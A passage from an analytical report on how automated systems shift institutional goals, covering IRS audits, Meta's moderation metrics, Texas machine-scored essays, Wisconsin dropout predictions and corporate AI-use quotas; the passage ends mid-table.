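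The software did make the narrower goal cheap to pursue. It can automatically compare a claim with birth and custody records, whereas records of self-employed people's earnings are much patchier. As budgets shrank, the IRS lost many of the examiners who do more difficult work, but it could keep sending letters. Without the software, the 1997 deal and the budget cuts would probably still have pushed audits towards EITC claimants, though perhaps fewer audits.

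Elected politicians authorised stricter EITC enforcement, but there is no sign that anyone chose to audit Black claimants about three times as often as others, or considered the $1.8 billion that the IRS might have found with a broader target. The IRS could have estimated the missed tax, since it was already auditing about 14,000 random returns a year to measure how accurately people report what they owe.

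## Content moderation: counting what automated systems catch

Like the IRS, social media companies know how many violations they caught but have to estimate how many they missed. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (and itself called Facebook until October 2021), now publishes figures for both caught and missed posts, but it published no estimate of the hate speech it missed until November 2020. The figures it did publish made its software look far more effective than some of its staff believed it was.

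Some of this software matches new uploads against known images and videos. The company relies on learned models to recognise new hate speech. These models estimate how likely a post is to break a rule.

### What the proactive rate leaves out

The *proactive rate* is the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. Meta's *Proactive rate*, which explains the method, counts everything the company acted on, so the figure also covers milder steps such as warning labels. Suppose that software finds *A* of the removed posts, users report the other *U*, and *M* violating posts stay up. Then

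proactive rate = *A* / (*A* + *U*)

share of violating posts removed = (*A* + *U*) / (*A* + *U* + *M*)

The missed posts, *M*, do not appear in the first formula. The invented figures below show what can happen with 1,000 violating posts.

| | Found by software | Removed after a report | Left up | Proactive rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 10 | 950 | 80% | 5.0% |
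| Better software | 90 | 10 | 900 | 90% | 10.0% |
| Same software, fewer reports handled | 40 | 2 | 958 | 95% | 4.2% |

Better software raises the proactive rate, but ignoring users raises it more, even though the company then removes fewer posts.

*Prevalence* is the share of all views that go to violating posts. Reviewers estimate it by labeling a sample of content. Facebook (2019) explained that it counts views because content does harm by being seen, and a few posts reach far more people than the rest. A prevalence of 0.05 percent means 5 of every 10,000 views are of violating posts. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day would see one every ten days, on average. Unlike the proactive rate, prevalence includes posts that both the software and the users missed, but measuring it takes more work.

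### How the rate came to stand for success

Facebook published its first enforcement figures in May 2018. Guy Rosen, the executive who presented most of these reports, wrote in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (2018) that the company did so to let people "judge our performance". Of the content Facebook removed, software had flagged 96 percent of the nudity but only 38 percent of the hate speech before anyone complained. Computers have trouble telling someone who attacks a person with a slur from someone who describes having heard it, according to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Axed 583 Million Fake Accounts, Enforcing Standards* (2018).

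That November, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called proactive detection by AI the most important improvement in how Facebook enforced its rules. In the note, which the Dutch health ministry later released among its own papers (VWS (2020)), he said he expected Facebook's systems to detect "the vast majority of problematic content" by the end of 2019. Checking this prediction would have required an estimate of all the problematic content, but Zuckerberg measured progress by proactive rates, such as a rise from 13 to 63 percent for hate speech in Myanmar in less than a year.

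The overall proactive rate for hate speech kept rising, to 89 percent in early 2020 and about 97 percent in 2021. In 2019 Facebook deliberately made posts harder for users to report, according to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), which draws on documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. The change gave the software more time to find posts first, which may explain part of the increase. One author of an internal report later thought the company might have gone too far, and a spokesperson said it had removed some of the obstacles to reporting.

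Facebook also cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints (the last row of the table), which made the software look more successful than it was, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. The motive seems to have been cost. Three-quarters of what Facebook spent on human moderators in 2019 went on responding to user reports, and one document set a goal of cutting the cost of hate speech review by 15 percent. Newslaundry (2021) describes a strategy note from that August that proposed saving money by reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts flagged by software and fewer appeals. The proposal to review fewer flagged posts suggests that Facebook was not interested only in its proactive rate. A spokesperson told the Daily Dot that a document on these savings did not call for budget cuts.

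In February 2020, Facebook published a white paper warning legislators that setting targets for how fast companies answer reports might lead companies to make reporting harder, and that requiring them to publish proactive rates could lead them to neglect accuracy. Douek (2020), in *Facebook's White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation*, pointed out that Facebook's own reports created similar incentives, because higher figures looked better whether or not moderation had improved.

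### The estimates inside the company

The Daily Maverick reports that in March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that AI accounted for more than 95 percent of the hate speech Facebook took down. The same month, a team of employees estimated that automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech views. For violence and incitement, the figure was 0.6 percent. In 2019, a senior engineer had estimated the share for hate speech at 2 percent, and thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the near future without a major change in strategy.

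To make these estimates, Facebook ran its tools on a sample of posts and had people check the results. The estimates largely or entirely leave out posts that the software deletes before anyone can see them, so the share of all hateful posts removed may have been higher. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the promise to catch the vast majority. Facebook penalised groups after five violations, and a data scientist noted that if it missed 95 percent of hate speech, a group might commit 100 violations before reaching that limit (5 / 0.05 = 100).

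Facebook could have removed more posts with the same software by accepting more wrongful removals. A model gives each post a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before it deletes the post automatically. Internal surveys found that users worldwide worried more about hate speech and violence than about wrongful removals. But insiders said the company's leaders cared more about avoiding wrongful removals, so engineers trained the models to favor leaving posts up. This partly explains the low removal share.

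Rosen (2021) replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, arguing that removals were the wrong thing to focus on because Facebook also showed suspicious posts to fewer people when it was not confident enough to delete them. The prevalence of hate speech had fallen to 0.05 percent, and Rosen called prevalence the most important metric and the one the company used internally. Rosen also conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

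This is a good answer to the objection that Facebook ignored missed posts. Hate speech can make up a tiny share of views even if the software deletes little of it, because most posts are about something else. But a worldwide average is a poor guide to any one country. Facebook estimated that it identified only 0.23 percent of hate speech in Afghanistan, where it lacked a list of slurs in the local languages. Showing a post to fewer people also leaves its author unpunished.

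Measured prevalence also depends on the people who label the sample. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better reviewer training and changed procedures. Facebook also judged its own work by prevalence, so the figure was not fully an audit measure.

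Outsiders can run a rougher check. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* describes an experiment in which Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. Facebook removed about half. The two researchers may have read the rules more strictly than Facebook did, but the proactive rate would not have included the posts Facebook left up.

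### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020, Facebook sent its content reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. This created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing and researchers can see what follows. The figures below come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

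| Pieces of content acted on, 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
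| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 0.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.3 million | 1.3 million |

The clearest effect was on suicide and self-injury content on Instagram, where enforcement fell by almost 80 percent, then recovered as reviewers returned. In Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), the company said it relied heavily on people to review this content. The figures for Facebook itself are weaker evidence. They also fell in the spring, from 1.7 million to 0.9 million, but they had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, mostly before the reviewers left.

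Hate speech enforcement more than doubled on Facebook because the company had extended its automated detection in several languages, not because the reviewers were gone. Enforcement stayed high in the autumn. More removals may also have meant more mistakes. Facebook later restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, without waiting for an appeal, and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate.

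Facebook did not change its rules on suicide and child exploitation that spring, and it gave these subjects priority for the reviewers it still had. Much of its output shifted towards what the software did well, which can look like goal drift from outside, but its goal had stayed the same. If managers had set the next year's targets from the spring figures, the shortage of reviewers might have led to a lasting change of priorities, but the autumn recovery suggests they did not.

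The shortage also affected the measurements. Facebook could not calculate the prevalence of nudity or violent content that quarter, yet it could still report a record proactive rate for hate speech. Appeals fell to almost nothing because the company often could not offer them, so a drop in successful appeals did not mean that the software was making fewer mistakes.

### Looking for less

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus automated detection on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. It wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Under this policy, a lower proactive rate for hate speech is expected and no longer a sign of failure. The company also rewrote its hate speech rules to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had banned.

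In the first quarter of 2025 Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the lowest number since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta blamed on a spike in March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved and the prevalence of most kinds of violation had stayed about the same.

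The fall in mistakes is less impressive than it sounds, because a company can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts. If it removes 50 posts and gets 5 wrong, instead of removing 100 and getting 10 wrong, it halves its mistakes but has the same error rate. The digital-rights group SMEX objected that the new rules also changed how Meta assesses and reports violations. A post that the rules now allow no longer counts towards prevalence, even if people see it just as often and find it just as hateful.

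Meta has since reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. It calls this a measure of enforcement precision, but in machine learning *precision* means the share of a system's flags that are correct. Meta instead divides its wrongful removals by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which nobody would think of removing. At a rate just under 0.1 percent, it would wrongly remove almost 100 million of every 100 billion posts.

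The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe their automated moderation and report more useful figures, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. They must also report how often they reverse decisions after complaints. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move to half-yearly reports to match the Act's timetable. But the Act's reporting rules do not require an estimate of prevalence, so a platform could report a very low error rate for its removals while missing most violations, especially if its software acted only on the most obvious ones.

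### Replacing the reviewers

Language models have since made it possible to automate more of the reviewers' work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would deploy the systems only where they consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also worked in the languages of 98 percent of people online, whereas the old systems covered about 80 languages. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

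By June, AI was doing about half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta planned to replace more than 90 percent of human review for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), so Hutchinson's headline overstates the plan. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* report behind these stories, adds that Meta could save billions of dollars a year.

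In November employees told the *Guardian* that the result was a mess. The systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and people whose posts were wrongly removed found it harder to get help. The newspaper reported that Meta had cut some teams by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

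Both accounts could be accurate. Employees hear about the failures, while the tests measure an average, which could improve even if the systems get worse at rare languages or suicide content. Human reviewers are also not a very high standard. Zuckerberg admitted in a 2018 note that they were wrong in more than one case in ten for some types of content. If reviewers still err in 10 percent of cases, 13 percent fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7 percent.

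Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. This would make larger samples affordable, but if similar models remove posts and label the sample, a hateful post that both misclassify will stay up and count as harmless. To catch these errors, Meta would need people to label at least part of the sample independently.

### Whether scale leaves any choice

People usually defend automation by saying that nobody could moderate so much content by hand. In 2018 about 30,000 people worked on enforcing Facebook's rules and reviewed some two million pieces of content a day. Facebook and Instagram users now produce at least 200 billion pieces a quarter, or about 2.2 billion a day. At the 2018 pace, Meta would need roughly 33 million people to check everything.

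But Facebook never checked everything. For most of its history it reviewed what users reported, and its size did not force it to make reporting harder in 2019. Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* argues that no method can moderate a platform this large well. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie instead concludes from the same difficulty that some platforms may be too big. Heer likewise points out that Meta chose to grow this large.

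Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach argue that even accurate software can hide the fact that decisions about speech are political. For example, Meta's 97 percent figure shows how much of the removed hate speech its software found first, but not what Meta counted as hate speech or how many wrongful removals it was willing to risk to catch more. Meta needs some automation because of its scale, but it still has to make those choices.

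### How far Meta's goal followed its software

In 2018 Facebook's stated goal was to give people a voice while preventing real-world harm and making them feel safe, but in practice it had mostly responded to complaints. Software let it act before anyone complained, which served the stated goal better because people usually complain only after seeing a post. Facebook also trained its systems first on terrorism and self-harm because of the danger, so ease of detection was not its only criterion.

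The strongest evidence of drift is from 2019, when reviewers spent less time on users' complaints and the published figures made this look like progress. Managers chose the savings, but there is no sign that anyone decided complaints mattered less to the company's purpose. Facebook would probably have looked for savings anyway, but without software to find posts, cutting the time spent on complaints would have visibly reduced enforcement, and the company would have had no rising proactive rate to cite.

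In 2025, Meta's leaders openly decided to use its software for less, even though it could detect more than ever. That decision does not fit the idea that institutions set their goals according to what their tools can do. By contrast, Zuckerberg wrote in his 2018 note that Facebook might allow more content for people who wanted it, but only once AI could reliably hide it from everyone else.

Suicide and self-injury content is a good first place to look for effects of the 2026 change, because enforcement there fell when Meta lost reviewers in the spring of 2020. If Meta's software still handles this content poorly, removing reviewers should reduce enforcement again, even while the average figures improve. The reviewers came back within months in 2020, but Meta now intends to manage with far fewer of them.

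## Education: machine-scored essays and dropout predictions

Like Meta, the Texas Education Agency has used software to replace thousands of people who judged written text. Since December 2023, a scoring program has graded most of the essays in the state's school tests. Wisconsin used a model for about a decade to predict which children would not finish high school on time. Students can now have software write their essays, so schools have had to think about why they assign essays at all.

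### How a program learns to score essays

Ellis Page developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s. A computer could not measure how apt a writer's words were, so Page had it count the words in each essay that were not on a list of common ones, because he expected better writers to use more unusual words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), by a retired director of university writing programmes, argues that most later systems still add up proxies of this kind.

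One of the best-known essay-scoring programs is e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which also runs the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list nine features in its 2014 version, including grammar errors, word length and the rarity of the vocabulary. E-rater gives each feature a weight, as the Dutch police's crime model did, and adds up the results. The weights are the values that bring the total closest to the target variable, the scores human graders gave a large set of past essays.

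Developers usually judge an essay-scoring program by how often it agrees with human graders. High agreement shows that the program can reproduce their scores on similar essays, but not that it measures what they look for. Suppose graders pass 100 essays and fail 100, and 80 of the passing essays but only 20 of the failing ones are long. A program that passes every long essay and fails every short one will agree with the graders on 160 of the 200, or 80 percent. If all the students then learn to pad their essays, the program will pass everyone, and it will agree only half the time with graders who ignore the padding.

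Perelman compares this to judging how well-read people are by the books on their shelves, which anyone can buy by the foot. Length seems to matter a great deal. Mark Shermis, a strong supporter of automated scoring, reported that several early programs gave Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates spent four weeks building the BABEL Generator to show how poorly the proxies could track good writing. Given one to three keywords, it produces pages of grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words, such as the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity".

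Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. Sixteen received the top score of 6, and none scored below 4. All but two of the top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. The other three programs the team could access also gave BABEL essays high scores.

These essays would not have earned a 6 on the real exam, because a trained person also scores each GRE essay, and if that score differs much from e-rater's, a second person's score replaces e-rater's. But the experiment shows that e-rater could not detect when an essay was meaningless, so its agreement with human graders must have come from something else.

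ETS responded with a filter, and Cahill and colleagues found that it could identify BABEL essays with 100 percent accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam essays, and human experts had already given all of those the lowest score or no score. Perelman replied that students couldn't bring BABEL into an exam anyway, but they could memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. He thought the filter would almost certainly miss this.

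Some evidence suggests that such tricks gain real students little. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90 percent of scores unchanged. Perelman points out that 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

Other programs have different weaknesses. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two neural networks, which learn their own features from the text. The networks gave one BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30, although one lowered its score because of the essay's rare words. A scoring model in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) could detect BABEL essays. Current language models would probably recognise them too, but a developer who checked only whether a model agreed with graders still would not know what the model's scores depended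 on.

### Texas replaces most of its graders

Texas adopted automated scoring as part of an attempt to test writing better. State law required the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) to rely less on multiple-choice questions, and the 2023 redesign called for six to seven times as many written answers. The Austin Chronicle reports that the education commissioner, Mike Morath, argued to legislators as early as 2022 that automated scoring would keep the new test within budget.

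The agency trains the scoring program on 3,000 essays that people have scored. The program scores every English response first, and at least a quarter then go to human scorers, including any it scored with low confidence. The program is a learned model because its scoring rules come from past examples, but officials stress that it does not keep learning from one response to the next, as they say ChatGPT does.

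The agency hired almost 10,000 fewer graders in 2024 than the roughly 15,000 it had used the year before, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. A spokesperson said that scoring everything by hand would now cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, so the extra cost would be about $5 or $6 per student.

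### The rise in zeros

The first tests with automated scoring took place in December 2023. According to the teachers' union Texas AFT, about eight in ten written responses on the English II exam scored zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring.

The Texas Tribune (2024) reported the agency's two explanations. Many students who take the December exam have already failed it once, and the redesign had changed the scoring rules. In December 2022 only a blank answer scored zero, but a year later an answer without structure or evidence could too.

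Neither available comparison isolates the effect of the scoring program. The spring and December 2023 exams had the same redesigned rules but different students, and the rules changed between the December 2022 and December 2023 exams, though the students were similar. Houston's results suggest that the new test could produce many zeros without the program. According to Texas Public Radio (2024), about 5 percent of the city's fourth graders scored zero on the written part in 2021 and 54 percent did in 2023, before automated scoring began. Having people score a random sample of the December 2023 essays without seeing the program's marks would have given a clearer answer.

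### What the rescoring shows

School districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Menchaca reports that requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about one for every five requests.

People had originally given 42 percent of the raised scores, so the total does not measure the program's mistakes alone. If people originally scored about a quarter of all responses, their scores were more than twice as likely to be raised as the program's ((42/25) / (58/75) ≈ 2.2). But the 2026 figures do not show whether people or the program score better, because the program sends people its hardest cases and districts choose which answers to challenge.

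Some scores would rise on rescoring even if neither the original scorer nor the second reader made systematic mistakes. If a second reader would change 40 percent of scores, up as often as down, then 20 percent would go up. Random disagreement does not easily explain the 2025 results for third graders. According to the educators' association ATPE, 85 percent of the third-grade tests that Dallas had sent for rescoring came back higher, as did 70 percent of those sent from across the state by then. Either the districts were very good at finding answers that had been scored too low, or the original scoring of third-grade answers was too harsh.

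San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that less than 0.5 percent of all open-ended reading responses had their scores changed in 2026. Most responses were never rescored, so this figure is not an error rate. In September 2026 the state gave about 27,200 students extra credit after a separate review, but the computer grading program had not scored any of those answers.

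Small corrections matter because the state uses STAAR results to grade schools from A to F and can take over a district after years of failing grades. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring in 2026, and 34 percent received higher scores. Districts pay $50 for each test whose score does not change, so the requests would have cost Dallas about $168,000. Together with the state's automatic rescoring, they helped five schools improve their grades, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Tribune's reporting.

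Since December 2025 the agency has automatically rescored long answers when a student is one point short of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency (2026)). One district therefore used its own requests for students who were two points short. Another made no requests because it decided they would not improve its scores or school grades. Both districts were looking for answers where a correction would count. A district has little reason to pay for a second reading of an essay far from any threshold, even if it was scored just as badly.

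### Whether teaching followed the program

Perelman predicts that teachers will have to drill students in long words and inflated prose if machines score important exams. ETS researchers reported a possible early example on one GRE task, where e-rater scored students from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human graders did. They suggested this might be because coaching schools had students memorise large chunks of text, which human graders recognised as slightly off topic but e-rater did not.

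Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that she had probably used AI to score one practice essay because she wanted students to get feedback from the kind of "evaluator" they would face in the exam. She also said she still aims to teach critical and creative writing, so her account shows at most a small change in exam practice.

Formulaic writing is also older than automated scoring. In 1983 a professor described a batch of college placement essays that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Students had been coached to write this way even though people would grade the essays, and the graders noticed. The prediction, the ETS explanation and Walker's account cannot show whether the program made teaching more formulaic. One way to find out would be to compare classroom assignments from before and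 after December 2023, ideally alongside assignments from a state that kept human graders.

Before the change, Texas's stated goal was to measure how well students read and write, but its tests already served to rank schools too. The program could reproduce graders' scores cheaply, while a careful second reading remained expensive. Spending on graders fell, and districts put more effort into contesting scores. Without the program, Texas might have hired more graders, but it might also have kept more multiple-choice questions. Even imperfect scores for written answers may measure reading and writing better than those questions do, though this advantage would shrink if teachers started teaching to the program's proxies.

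### Predicting who will drop out

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to raise graduation rates and reduce the large gaps between groups of students. It used more than 40 pieces of information, such as attendance, test scores, suspensions, family income and race, to estimate each student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. The system was trained on data from earlier students whose outcomes were known.

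Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders with what later happened to them.

| DEWS risk label | Approximate share of students | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% |
| High | 11% | Under 70% |

DEWS was good at ranking students. Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, it would give the on-time graduate the better score about 80 percent of the time. But most students it labeled high-risk still graduated on time.

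The ranking also worked against one of the system's aims. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80 percent, White students scored around 35 out of 100 and other students around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped White students before other students at equal risk.

### Whether the predictions helped anyone

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect on graduation by comparing students just above and below the cut-off between labels. DEWS labeled students high-risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually 3 points, was below 78.5. With that margin, a student who scored 75.4 was labeled high-risk and one who scored 75.6 was labeled moderate-risk. Such students should be almost identical apart from the label, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably come from how schools responded to the label.

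The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have helped a lot or not at all. The estimate covers only students near the cut-off, so it cannot show whether schools helped the students at greatest risk.

The education department offered training and recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did in response. A high-risk label might lead to tutoring in one school and nothing in another. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores at least once a year.

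In an experiment with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, researchers randomly chose about half to adopt an early warning system. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the experiment as evidence that such systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Perdomo and colleagues describe the fall in absence as small and note that the schools had trouble implementing the system.

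### Helping students or helping schools

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. They then used each model to select the 11 percent of students with the highest predicted risk. Of those selected with individual data, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those selected with school and district data.

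The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so each model would select about 7,150. If help raises every selected student's chance of graduating by 5 points, about 360 more students would graduate with either model.

That conclusion depends on help having the same effect in both groups. Suppose help enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so. Selecting students by individual predictions would then add about 350 graduates, and selecting them by school-level predictions would add about 290. School-level selection could also do better, because the students it chose had better attendance and test scores and so may have needed less help to graduate.

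Focusing on schools also makes other kinds of help possible, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all students who leave without a diploma. However, school-level predictions would overlook struggling students in successful districts. They work well in Wisconsin because the state is so segregated by income and race, and the researchers warn against assuming they would work as well elsewhere.

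Wisconsin's education department could rank students by dropout risk fairly well but had no systematic record of what schools did about it. That alone does not show that its goal drifted from preventing dropouts to predicting them. The study of DEWS contains no evidence that the department had previously done more to help students, or that the system took money or staff time away from helping them. Schools already had too few effective ways to keep students from dropping out. National concern about dropouts and a 2001 federal law that made schools collect more data both came before the system. DEWS probably reinforced the habit of looking for the problem in individual students, but it may also have brought some of them help.

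In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) suspended DEWS to look for tools that would better meet schools' current needs. The state's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92 percent in 2024–25. Most of that year's graduates were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still running, so the record is not evidence that students did better without the predictions.

### When students can have the essay written for them

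A teacher who sets an essay usually wants students to learn to research, think and write. The finished essay was a reasonable proxy for that learning while students had to do most of the work themselves. A language model can now produce the essay without the student learning anything, so the essay is a much less valid measure, even though the school's goal can stay the same.

Walker responded by returning to paper and pencil. Her students recently wrote a long research paper by hand and typed it only at the end. She says many English teachers made similar changes in the past year. Writing by hand protects the learning goal because students still have to do the research and revise their drafts. It also uses class time, and Walker's students must still take a state exam that a machine will score.

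Supervised exams can also ensure that students do their own work, but they measure a narrower skill. Perelman complained that the GRE's 30-minute essays were partly typing tests. Students can't do much research or revision in that time, so a school that replaced all its long essays with such exams would have secure results for only part of what it used to teach. An oral exam can test whether students understand what they submitted, but a teacher with 150 students would need 25 hours to give each one ten minutes.

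AI detectors take less work than changing the assignment, but they can accuse innocent students. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It will flag 80 guilty students and 18 innocent ones. If only 20 essays are AI-written, it will flag 16 guilty students and about 20 innocent ones. These rates are invented, but any detector that wrongly flags some essays will have this problem when few students cheat. A school that relied on a detector would also reward students for making AI text harder to recognise.

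A school may reasonably decide that students no longer need to practise something a machine does well. If the people responsible for the curriculum decide this openly, the change of goal is authorised. But the same change could happen without a decision if one teacher after another dropped the long essay because it had become too hard to supervise. Extended writing would still be in the curriculum, but students would practise it less and less. Generative AI would be a direct cause of this drift, since the essays were worth setting until AI could write them for free. A school could check for the drift by counting how many long pieces each student writes without AI in a year.

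## Companies that set targets for using AI

While schools tried to limit how much students used AI, some employers worried that their staff used it too little. Employers adopt AI tools as a means to better or faster work, but several large companies began to measure how much each employee used them, and at least one threatened to fine people who did not use them enough.

AI use is much easier to measure than the value of the work. Chat tools log every query, and suppliers usually charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Amazon's engineering leaders described the difficulty of measuring value in a memo to software engineers, published in Terkowitz's *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026). They wrote that the results they care about can take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends,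 so the company has sometimes counted tokens, adoption of AI tools or changes to code instead.

Companies can also have a good reason to set these targets. Learning a new tool takes time, and employees may fear losing their jobs if they show what AI can do. A target may get people to try a tool that they later find useful.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studies a large Chinese medical-device company under the name MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. But only 14.8 percent of employees tried it in the first month.

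On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the quota once would get a warning, and those who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. Despite the threat of fines, only 59.1 percent had used the assistant at least once by the end of June. The quota probably caused much of the increase in use, since 31.2 percent of employees first used the assistant in April. But it applied to every branch at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have started anyway.

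Many of those who did use the assistant used it just enough to meet the target. Among people who used it in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5 percent submitted more than 220. They also left many of their queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7 to 8 percent.

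The researchers had the text of every query and counted one as repeated if it exactly matched another the same person had sent earlier that month. They also used a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to classify each query as clearly related to the person's work, weakly related, or personal and off-task. They gave the model the person's position and department but not the date or the quota. A question about aligning columns in a spreadsheet was weakly related, and a request for a groom's wedding speech was off-task. Three people classified 1,000 random queries using the same categories, and the model's labels closely matched the majority view (Cohen's kappa was 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

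Under the quota of 200, 31 percent of queries were repeated or off-task. The real share of filler may have been higher, because neither check would have caught reworded old questions or questions about products the person already knew well. But some exact repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer.

### What happened when the quota fell to 100

After three months, branches reported that employees found the quota time-consuming and hard to meet. Headquarters lowered it from 200 to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 adopted the lower quota in July, eight more did so by December, and 15 kept the old one all year.

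Because of this confusion, the researchers could measure how employees' use changed when their branch switched to the lower quota, then subtract the change over the same months in branches that still required 200. Suppose average use fell from 110 queries to 75 in branches that switched and from 110 to 104 in the others. The lower quota would then account for 29 of the 35 queries lost, because the other six would probably have been lost anyway. This method works only if the branches would otherwise have followed similar trends. Their trends were similar before the switch, and neither their size nor their earlier AI use predicted when they switched.

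| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
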